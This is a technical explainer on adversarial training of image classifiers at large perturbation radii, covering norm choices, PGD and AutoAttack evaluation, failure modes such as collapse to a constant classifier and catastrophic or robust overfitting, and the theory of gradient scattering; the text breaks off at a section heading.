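# Adversarial training at large perturbation radii: why it fails, and which other perturbation sets have been tried

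## Perturbation sets, norms and what a radius of 0.1 means

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer. The standard examples come from image classification. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network labelled 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack on the same images.

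Adversarial training is the usual defence. An attack alters each example during training, and the network has to learn the original label for the altered version. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, still count it among the most effective ways to make a network robust. Before training, researchers must choose the perturbation set, which contains the altered versions of an input that should keep its label. In most of the literature this set is a ball containing everything within a fixed distance ε, the radius, of the original input. The set is the core of the threat model, which specifies everything an attacker may do and know.

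The usual radius depends on the distance measure, the scale and the number of dimensions. The figure people sometimes give, "around 0.1", is therefore about right for a couple of settings but wrong by a factor of three to six for several others.

### The objective and one training step

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

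Here x is an image with label y from the data distribution D, θ are the network's weights, L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse, and δ is any perturbation in the permitted set Δ. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) defines Δ for a ball as all δ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$ for which x + δ stays in [0,1], so that the result is still a valid image.

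Solving the inner problem exactly is NP-hard, as Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, note. Trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). With a limit on the change to each pixel value, one training step runs like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and start each δ at a random point of the set.
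2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Add α times the sign of that gradient to δ, so that each value moves by the step size α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Project back onto the set: cut every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε, and clip the image to [0,1].
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. Then compute the loss on x + δ and update the weights by ordinary gradient descent, treating δ as a constant.

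On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 attack steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, they used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Seven steps of 2 add up to 14, so most perturbations can cross to the far edge of the perturbation set, and the projection is needed to keep them inside it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) compresses the attack into one step of full length:

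$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The attack changes every value by the full ε, apart from any clipping, so the perturbation always lands in a corner of the permitted cube. It takes much less computation, but it works well only where the loss is close to linear across the set. Mądry and colleagues found that this is often true for small ε but not for large ε.

Danskin's theorem says that, for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient at an exact inner maximiser gives a descent direction for the outer problem. Neither condition holds here, since common network layers have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maximisers, so the case for step 5 is mostly experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found many separate local maxima with very similar loss values. They also saw the adversarial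 loss fall steadily during training. They concluded that a network robust to PGD should be robust to any attack that relies on gradients alone. This held up better for their own models than for many later defences.

### Measuring robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can test every perturbation, so in practice the term means accuracy on the worst inputs that a stated attack finds, which is always at least as high as the ideal figure. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a single perturbation radius, its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against the seven-step PGD used in its training, and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD.

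Verification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by formally proving that no perturbation in the set changes the network's answer. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, study certified training, which aims to produce networks that admit such proofs. One of their CIFAR-10 networks kept 68.39% accuracy under attack at a radius of 2/255, and a verifier proved 65.08%, so the true value lies between the two. The adversarially trained network that served as its teacher kept 72.41% under attack, but the verifier could not settle any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. For most adversarially trained models, then, attacks provide the only evidence of robustness.

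This makes the choice of attack important, and the training attack is a poor choice. A network can score well against it because the gradients mislead the search while the adversarial inputs are still there. This is gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced one simple route to it. Write $z_i$ for the network's raw score (logit) for class i and $p_i$ for the probability computed from those scores. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

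$$\sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x\,(z_i - z_y)$$

If the network is nearly certain of the right class, $p_y$ is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and the expression rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, so PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any of the network's decisions. Croce and Hein divided the logits of one published CIFAR-10 defence by constants up to 1,000, and PGD began to work against it after having been almost useless.

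Their remedy was AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings. The first is a version of PGD that picks its own step size: it starts at 2ε and halves the step when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stalled. The second runs the same search on a loss built to resist rescaling. In its basic form this is

$$-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

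where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits, so that a constant factor cancels. (The ensemble uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.) The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the network's output scores and no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

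Croce and Hein ran this set of attacks on 49 deterministic models from published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. The variety of attacks mattered for another model, where FAB failed completely, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. The CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group lost only three points, to 44.04%. Gowal and colleagues saw milder masking in their own experiments, where a large network trained with a modified loss scored 71.08% against twenty-step PGD and 60.63% against stronger attacks.

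AutoAttack is still commonly used to measure robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and diversity of attacks, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimal test, and a model that passes may still fail against an attack designed specifically for that model.

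### Three norms, one number

An image with d pixel values is a list of d numbers, and so is a perturbation. Three measures of its size are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\textstyle\sum_i|\delta_i|$$

L∞ is the largest change to any single value, L2 the Euclidean length, and L1 the total of all the changes. They satisfy

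$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The left inequality becomes an equality when only one value changes, and the right one does when all values change by the same magnitude. The L1 norm is at most d times the L∞ norm.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. If the values are scaled from 0 to 1, an L∞ radius of 8/255, or 0.031, lets each one move by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. If they all move that far, the L2 length of the change is 0.031 × 55.4, or 1.74, and the L1 length is about 96. An L2 change of 0.1 spread evenly over the image moves each value by 0.1/55.4, or 0.46/255. This is less than half a brightness step, so saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round it away. But an attacker can also put the whole L2 change into one value, which then moves by 25.5/255, more than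 the L∞ limit of 8/255. Neither set therefore contains the other, but the L2 set is much smaller for attacks that spread their changes widely, as most do.

Kireev and colleagues calculate that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per value has an L2 length of about 2.77 on a CIFAR-10 image, almost 28 times the radius of 0.1.

The conversion between L∞ and L2 radii depends on the dimension d. An L∞ radius of 0.1 allows an L2 length of up to 2.8 on MNIST, where d is 784, 5.5 on CIFAR-10, and 38.8 on a 224 by 224 colour image, a common size for ImageNet. Conversely, an L2 radius of 0.1 on an image of that size, if spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.07/255.

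A simpler mistake is to compare radii measured on different scales. Mądry and colleagues use a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10, but on a common scale the CIFAR-10 radius is nearly ten times smaller. Some pipelines, such as the one in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), only divide pixel values by 255. Others, including the one in *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, also subtract the training data's mean and divide by its standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25, a radius of 0.1 applied after standardising is 0.025 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

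### The usual radii

The customary radii differ by data set, norm and purpose. Three further works help establish these values. Robey (2024) trains at the standard L∞ radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the dissertation *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) applies certified training to generative models. All radii in the table are on the 0-to-1 scale, and the fourth column gives the largest L2 length of a perturbation that each radius allows.

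| Data and purpose | Norm | Radius | Largest L2 length | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | L∞ | 0.3 | 8.4 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017; Robey, 2024 |
| MNIST, certified training | L∞ | 0.1 and 0.3 | 2.8 and 8.4 | *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, 2025; Melis and colleagues, 2026 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | L∞ | 8/255 (0.031) | 1.74 | Wang and Liu, 2025; *SORA*, 2026; *Auto-ART*, 2026 |
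| CIFAR-10, certified training | L∞ | 2/255 and 8/255 | 0.43 and 1.74 | *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, 2025; Melis and colleagues, 2026 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | L2 | 128/255 (0.50) | 0.50 | Croce and Hein, 2020; Gowal and colleagues, 2020 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | L∞ | 4/255 (0.016) | 6.1 | Croce and Hein, 2020 |
| CIFAR-10, robustness to common corruptions | L2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Kireev and colleagues, 2021 |

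The L∞ values for MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from current papers. The ImageNet row and the two L2 rows rest on work from 2020 and 2021, so they are weaker evidence of current practice. The last row also has a different purpose, which is accuracy on images damaged by noise, blur, weather effects and compression, with no attacker involved. Kireev and colleagues tried L2 radii from 0.01 to 1.0 for this purpose and found 0.1 best. Their best L∞ radius was 1/255.

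None of these numbers follows from theory. Melis and colleagues say they chose theirs to align with recent literature, and *SORA* uses 8/255 because earlier work did. For the grey-scale data set TissueMNIST, *SORA* lowers the radius to 3/255 to avoid distorting images enough to change their true labels. The radius can also depend on what it is used for. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Melis and colleagues certify robustness at 1/255, while *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* uses attacks at 8/255.

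A radius of around 0.1 is therefore usual for L2 training on CIFAR-10 for robustness to corruptions, and for L∞ certified training on MNIST, where it is the smaller of two customary values. The usual radius is three times as large for ordinary adversarial training on MNIST and five times as large for L2 attacks on CIFAR-10. For L∞ attacks on colour images it is smaller, about a third of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and a sixth on ImageNet. *Auto-ART* does include L∞ 0.1 in a list of attack strengths for testing, which runs from 0.01 to 0.3. But *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) plots accuracy for attack strengths up to 0.4 on MNIST and only up to 0.067 on CIFAR-10.

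Robustness at an L∞ radius of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 is very hard to achieve. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for a mid-sized network trained with ten-step PGD at several radii. Robust accuracy was 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255 and 22.29% at 16/255. At 32/255 (0.125), it was 11.48%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

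## What counts as failure at a large radius

Adversarial training can fail in several ways when the radius is too large. Researchers often say that it "fails to converge" in all of these cases, although in some of them it does converge. The network may learn to give the same answer to every image. Its weights may keep shifting until the last update. If the training attack takes only one step, the network may abruptly lose its robustness partway through training. Or training may finish normally but produce a network that has lost too much accuracy.

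A training log, usually updated once per epoch (one pass through the training images), is enough to tell these outcomes apart if it includes clean accuracy, gradient size, and accuracy against an attack stronger than the training attack. The last row of the table below is robust overfitting, a decline in robustness on test images. It also happens at ordinary radii, so it is not a sign that the radius is too large.

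| Outcome | Loss on attacked training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant classifier | Stays near that of a blind guess (2.30 for ten classes) | Equals the share of one class | Equals clean accuracy |
| Weights that never settle | Falls, but gradients stay large to the end | Can be good | Can be good |
| Catastrophic overfitting | Falls against the one-step training attack | Stays well above chance | Drops suddenly, often to near zero, against multi-step attacks |
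| Poor bargain | Falls and levels off | Well below that of a network trained at a smaller radius | Higher at the large radius with some methods, lower with others |
| Robust overfitting | Keeps falling | Roughly steady on small images | Peaks, then declines, on test images only |

### The same answer for every image

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, retrained the MNIST network from Mądry's group at ten L∞ radii from 0.1 to 1.0. They kept the original 40 PGD steps and set the step size to 2ε/40, so that the attack could cross the full permitted range at every radius. They tested each network with the same attack used to train it.

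| L∞ radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.38 | 95.53 |
| 0.2 | 99.00 | 92.65 |
| 0.3 | 98.16 | 91.14 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 11.35 | 11.35 |
| 0.7 | 10.28 | 10.28 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 11.35 | 11.35 |

Accuracy declines slowly up to a radius of 0.3 and then drops by about 80 points. The values after the drop are those of a network that gives every image the same answer. Of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, 1,135 show the digit 1 and 1,028 show the digit 7, so a network that always answers "1" scores 11.35% and one that always answers "7" scores 10.28%. Such a network has identical clean and robust accuracy because no perturbation can change its answer.

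The loss of such a network is just as easy to recognise. If it gives each of ten classes a probability of 1/10, its cross-entropy loss on any image is

$$-\ln\tfrac{1}{10}=\ln 10\approx 2.303$$

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that a linear classifier with all its weights at zero has exactly this loss for any input and radius. On MNIST, a constant classifier can lower the loss slightly, to about 2.301, by giving each digit a probability equal to its share of the training set. The most common digits there are 1 and then 7, which is probably why the collapsed networks predicted those two. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of each class, so a constant classifier scores exactly 10% on its test set. If the 11.48% that ten-step PGD training reached at 32/255 comes from the full test set, that network did not predict the same class for every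 image.

Sharma and Chen concluded that 0.3 was the largest radius at which this network could learn, and found this understandable because larger perturbations are clearly visible. But they also report that the noise is already obvious at 0.3, where training worked well, so visibility does not explain the sudden drop.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) recorded the training loss of a small convolutional network trained on MNIST for 30 epochs and of ResNet-50, a much deeper standard network, trained on CIFAR-10 for 150. The loss did not fall adequately at radii above about 0.35 on MNIST or above 16/255 on CIFAR-10. Because this loss was measured on the training images, it shows that the networks never learned to handle the attacked training images, rather than memorising them and then doing badly on new ones.

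Shaeiri and colleagues then tried to rescue the MNIST runs at 0.4 by changing the set-up. They tried:

- a different standard scheme for drawing the random starting weights, and also weights from a network trained on clean images;
- two optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates), stochastic gradient descent with and without momentum and Adam, each with learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001;
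- batch sizes from 16 to 10,000 images;
- a larger network, ResNet-18, with several optimiser settings;
- other step sizes for the PGD attack.

None of these made multi-step training work. Replacing PGD with the one-step FGSM attack lowered the loss, but the resulting network showed gradient masking. The search makes it less likely that a badly chosen learning rate or too small a network caused the failure. Some combination of settings might still work, since Shaeiri and colleagues mostly changed one setting at a time. Liu and colleagues trained another small network, LeNet, at a constant radius of 0.4 without a collapse, so 0.4 is not a fixed limit.

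Signs of failure appear well before the end of a run. Liu and colleagues followed CIFAR-10 networks through their first 2,000 weight updates. With a large radius, the gradients were small and the weights stayed close to their starting values, whereas with a small radius the gradients were large, the weights moved away quickly, and the error on attacked training images fell. Some networks leave this early plateau later, so a slow start does not always end in a constant classifier. But if every unit in one layer outputs zero for every training image, the layers before it receive no gradient, and longer training cannot help.

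### Weights that never settle

In optimisation, convergence usually means that the gradient shrinks towards zero and the weights stop changing. A constant classifier can meet this definition even though many useful adversarially trained networks do not.

Liu and colleagues also measured gradients over the last 2,000 updates of their CIFAR-10 runs. The gradient was almost zero in ordinary training on clean images but not in adversarial training, where it was larger at larger radii. They describe the adversarially trained networks as still "bouncing around" at the end of training.

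Shaeiri and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They plotted how much the adversarial loss and the weights changed between epochs, and judged that training had reached a local Nash equilibrium, a point where neither the attacker nor the trainer can gain from a small change. The two results may be compatible, because they rest on different measurements. How far the weights move depends on the learning rate as well as the gradient. In their CIFAR-10 runs, they cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001, so the weights would have slowed down even if the gradients had stayed large. Checking whether training has reached a stationary point requires logging the gradient itself.

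A network can be useful without having converged in the strict sense. For example, a ResNet-18 that Liu and colleagues trained at a constant radius of 8/255 had a clean accuracy of about 81% and a robust accuracy of 45% against ten-step PGD. Large gradients late in training are therefore a reason to check the network's accuracy more closely, but they do not show that training has failed.

### Robustness that disappears in a few epochs

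Single-step training can fail in a way that looks like improvement if only accuracy against the single-step attack is logged. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) gives an example with a variant of ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 13, test accuracy against ten-step PGD suddenly dropped, and at the same time accuracy against FGSM jumped on both training and test images.

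*Fast is better than free* (2020) named this event catastrophic overfitting. In the runs it describes, accuracy against PGD fell to 0% even on the training data. Several choices made the fall more likely, including an attack that starts from the unaltered image, too large an attack step, and some learning-rate schedules and numbers of epochs. Because the network overfits to the weak attack used in training, the paper recommends measuring accuracy against PGD, a stronger attack, on a small batch of training images during training, and stopping when it falls. This recovers some of the lost robustness.

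The same check exposes masked gradients in cases like Shaeiri and colleagues' FGSM run at radius 0.4 on MNIST, where the loss fell. It also distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from collapse to a constant answer. A constant classifier keeps its robust accuracy of about 10% against any attack because its output never changes. After catastrophic overfitting, robust accuracy can fall below that, even to zero, while the network still classifies clean images.

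This failure occurs even at 8/255, the usual radius on CIFAR-10, and it remains a concern for fast training methods. *SORA* includes plain FGSM training among its baselines, despite this known weakness, to test how well other methods avoid it.

### Training that works at too high a price

A network may also learn steadily at a large radius and end up worse than one trained at a smaller radius. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and 16/255 with standard PGD training, TRADES, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) and friendly adversarial training (FAT). TRADES adds to the ordinary loss on clean images a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image. Before each update, AWP also shifts the weights in a direction that raises the loss,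 so that the network learns to tolerate small changes to them. FAT stops the attack on an image once the network has misclassified it a set number of times, and raises that number as training goes on.

The table gives accuracy in percent. GAMA is a strong gradient-based attack, and Square is the random search from AutoAttack.

| Method | Training radius | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
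|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 | 26.47 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 | 32.25 |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.36 | 48.14 | 15.18 | 25.07 |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.27 | 47.34 | 22.93 | 29.47 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 19.27 | 27.82 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 10.10 | 18.87 |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47 | 49.87 | 19.66 | 28.51 |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.55 | 15.92 | 24.16 |

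With PGD, increasing the training radius to 16/255 raises accuracy against GAMA at 16/255 by 11 points, but it lowers clean accuracy by 16 points and slightly reduces robustness at 8/255. If every input is either clean or attacked with GAMA at 16/255, the network trained at 16/255 makes fewer errors overall only when attackers alter more than about 60% of the inputs, so it is a poor choice for most uses. With FAT, the larger radius changes accuracy less, raising it by 8 points against GAMA and lowering it by 9 on clean images.

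With TRADES and AWP, networks trained at 16/255 are worse in every column, including accuracy at 16/255, than networks trained at 8/255. A developer who wanted robustness at 16/255 and had only these versions of the two methods would do better to train at 8/255.

This is degradation rather than non-convergence, because all eight networks classify at least 64% of clean images correctly, which a stalled network could not do. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to perturbations that make an image resemble another class while training still uses the old label. At 16/255, the TRADES network scores 10.10% against GAMA, almost exactly what a constant classifier would get, yet its clean accuracy is 75.30%. Clean accuracy therefore has to be logged too, since robust accuracy alone cannot distinguish this network from a constant classifier.

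### Robust overfitting

The remaining source of confusion is overfitting, which has little to do with a large radius. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry's group at 8/255, training for 200 epochs and cutting the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Over the same period, the network kept improving on attacked training images, and its clean accuracy on test images rose by half a point.

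The same pattern appeared on other data sets. Between the best epoch and the end of training, robust accuracy fell by 6.6 points on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On ImageNet at 4/255 the drop was 22.8 points, though results there varied widely from epoch to epoch and clean accuracy fell too. For L2 training on CIFAR-10 at 128/255, the drop was only 2.7 points. Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor larger networks prevented the decline, although larger networks were more robust overall.

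Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting. In robust overfitting, the network gets worse on test images, but not on training images, against the same attack it trained on. Catastrophic overfitting is visible even on the training images when the network is tested with a stronger attack. Rice and colleagues saw both in their FGSM runs. With an attack step of 10/255, long training eventually led to catastrophic overfitting. Reducing the step to 7/255 prevented that, but robust accuracy still fell from a peak of 46.3% to 40.2% at the end of training.

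The most effective remedy tested was to stop training early and keep the best version of the network. This brought plain PGD training to 56.8% robust accuracy, matching the published 56.6% for TRADES. Choosing the best epoch by its test-set score slightly inflates these peak figures.

Robust overfitting can distort any comparison between radii. If a comparison uses the best epoch of one network and the last epoch of the other, a gap of eight points on CIFAR-10 may have nothing to do with the radius. A fair comparison uses the best epoch at each radius, chosen on images outside the training and test sets.

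## Why multi-step training stalls or stays unstable

When the radius is large, the weights hardly leave their starting values early in multi-step training, and the gradients stay large at the end. Liu and colleagues attribute both problems to the fact that the worst-case input depends on the weights, so every update to the network also changes the images it has to classify. They prove that a constant classifier is the best available linear model when the radius is large enough, but they prove much less for neural networks, where they rely mainly on measurements.

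### Linear models: zero weights become the best choice

The simplest example in their paper has one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss

$$g(x,\theta)=\ln\big(1+e^{\theta x}\big)$$

The loss falls as θx becomes more negative, so the model should learn a negative weight. The attacker may replace x with any x′ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and wants θx′ to be as large as possible. The attacker therefore picks 1 − ε when θ is negative and 1 + ε when θ is positive, which gives a worst-case loss of

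$$g_\varepsilon(\theta)=\ln\big(1+e^{\theta+\varepsilon|\theta|}\big)$$

| Radius | Worst-case input at θ = −2 | Loss at θ = −2 | Loss at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

At a radius of 0.6, confident predictions still reduce the loss, and a weight of −4 would lower it further, to 0.18. At 1.2, the attacker can push the input past zero, so a confident model gives a confident wrong answer. A weight of −4 then gives a loss of 1.17, and the lowest possible loss is ln 2, which the model gets for every input at θ = 0. The best weight becomes zero once ε reaches 1, the distance from x to zero.

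The same thing happens in a linear classifier with K classes, where the score of each class is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Liu and colleagues prove that above some radius, no weights give a lower worst-case loss than setting them all to zero. With all weights at zero, the loss is ln K at every radius, the same as for blind guessing. For any other fixed weights, the worst-case loss cannot fall as the radius grows, because a larger ball contains the smaller one. The proof combines these facts with the convexity of the loss.

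Collapse is guaranteed when ε is at least the norm of x, because the attacker can then replace x with an all-zero input. Every class scores zero on that input, so the loss is ln K whatever the weights are. For an image with a fully white pixel, this condition requires an L∞ radius of 1, but collapse may begin at a much smaller radius.

Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, reach a similar result for linear regression. They assume normally distributed inputs with independent coordinates, L2 attacks, and training that starts from zero weights. With d input values and n training examples, they find a critical radius of order √(d/n). At radii well below it, the weights follow nearly the same path as in clean training. At radii well above it, the fitted weights shrink towards zero as d and n grow, unless n is much larger than d, in which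 case they only differ from the clean solution.

Neither proof extends to deep networks in general, because their loss is not convex in the weights. However, most initialization schemes set the weights close to zero, and the one-weight example shows why leaving that region could be slow. At radius ε, the slope of the loss just to the left of θ = 0 is (1 − ε)/2. The slope is 0.5 in clean training and 0.2 at ε = 0.6, so gradient descent takes steps less than half as large towards useful values at that radius. At ε = 1.2 the slope is −0.1, and gradient descent moves the weight back towards zero.

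### Why the worst-case input can jump

For neural networks, Liu and colleagues start by assuming that the loss is smooth. With g as the loss on one image and ∇ as the gradient with respect to the weights, they assume

$$\|\nabla g(x,\theta_1)-\nabla g(x,\theta_2)\|\le L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|$$

$$\|\nabla g(x_1,\theta)-\nabla g(x_2,\theta)\|\le L_{\theta x}\,\|x_1-x_2\|_p$$

The constant $L_{\theta\theta}$ limits how fast the gradient changes when only the weights change, and $L_{\theta x}$ limits how fast it changes when only the image changes.

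In adversarial training, the training inputs change along with the weights. Suppose the loss has two separate peaks inside the permitted ball, with heights of 1.50 and 1.49. A tiny weight update could reverse their order. The worst-case loss would hardly change, but the worst-case input would jump from one peak to the other, and the gradient would then be computed on a different image.

Experiments by Mądry and colleagues suggest that such near-ties are common. They found many local maxima with similar losses around individual images. These maxima were about as far apart as random points in the ball, the corresponding perturbations were close to perpendicular, and the loss dipped between them.

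To see how large the effect on the gradient can be, let $x_1$ be the worst-case input for weights $\theta_1$ and $x_2$ the one for $\theta_2$. Adding and subtracting $\nabla g(x_1,\theta_2)$ splits the change in gradient into two parts:

$$\|\nabla g(x_1,\theta_1)-\nabla g(x_2,\theta_2)\|\le \|\nabla g(x_1,\theta_1)-\nabla g(x_1,\theta_2)\|+\|\nabla g(x_1,\theta_2)-\nabla g(x_2,\theta_2)\|$$

The smoothness assumptions bound these parts by $L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|$ and $L_{\theta x}\|x_1-x_2\|_p$. Both inputs lie within ε of the original image, so they are at most 2ε apart, and

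$$\|\nabla g_\varepsilon(x,\theta_1)-\nabla g_\varepsilon(x,\theta_2)\|\le L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

Averaging over the training set gives the same bound for the full loss. In clean training ε is zero, so a small change in the weights can change the gradient only a little, and a short enough step downhill reliably lowers the loss. In adversarial training the term $2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$ remains however close the two sets of weights are, so the gradient can change sharply between them. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering.

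The one-weight example reaches this limit exactly. At θ = 0 the gradient is x′/2, so $L_{\theta x}$ is 1/2 and the extra term equals ε. As θ crosses zero, the worst-case input jumps from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, so the gradient jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at a radius of 0.6, and from −0.1 to 1.1 at a radius of 1.2.

At the larger radius the two gradients have opposite signs, so gradient descent with a constant step size never settles. One step from the positive side lowers θ by 1.1 times the step size. It then takes about eleven steps, each 0.1 times the step size, to bring θ back above zero, and the cycle repeats. Training each side to completion before the other responds is worse. If the attacker's input stays fixed at −0.2, the best weight is as large and positive as possible. The attacker then switches to 2.2, the best weight becomes as large and negative as possible, and the attacker returns to −0.2.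 This repeats forever, even though θ = 0 minimises the worst-case loss.

The norm also matters. In a linear two-class model with weight vector w and labels y of +1 or −1, an attack raises the loss on an example to

$$\ln\big(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_q}\big)$$

For a linear model, the adversarial loss contains the L1 norm of the weights under an L∞ attack and the L2 norm under an L2 attack. The L1 norm has a kink wherever any single weight is zero, while the L2 norm has one only where all the weights are zero, so the usual L∞ ball gives linear models a rougher loss than the L2 ball does.

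### What the bound leaves open

The term $2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$ is an upper limit. In an actual network the gradient may change much less, and it does not jump if the worst-case input moves smoothly with the weights. Liu and colleagues show that the bound is tight, but to reach it the two worst-case inputs must be 2ε apart, at opposite ends of the ball. $L_{\theta x}$ is also unknown for real networks and may differ between networks trained at different radii, so doubling the radius need not double the scattering.

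Inferring a jump in the gradient from a jump in the input requires the further assumption that different inputs produce different weight gradients. One conference reviewer of the paper by Liu and colleagues objected that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. Another pointed out that the theory does not explain scattering in networks built from ReLU units, which most image classifiers use. These units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so they have a kink at zero and violate the theory's smoothness assumptions.

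The paper's appendix extends the bound to ReLU networks by adding two constants that account for the kinks in these networks. These constants remain when ε is zero, so the bound also allows sudden gradient changes in clean training of ReLU networks, which usually works. A large bound is therefore weak evidence that training will fail.

A second theorem concerns the end of training. For stochastic gradient descent with a constant, suitably small step size and a long enough run, Liu and colleagues state that

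$$P\big(\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_t)\|>\gamma\,\varepsilon L_{\theta x}\big)<\frac{4}{\gamma^2-2\gamma+4}\qquad(\gamma\ge 2)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon$ is the average worst-case loss. (The inequalities in their proof seem to give 4/(γ − 2)² instead, which is weaker and has no content until γ exceeds 4.) With ε = 0, the theorem implies that the gradient goes to zero. With a positive radius it only implies that gradients much larger than $\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$ are rare.

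Liu and colleagues take this to mean that large gradients become more likely as the radius grows. But the theorem only proves that the upper limit on their probability grows. It would still be true if every gradient vanished, so experiments are needed to show that they don't.

### Measurements on CIFAR-10

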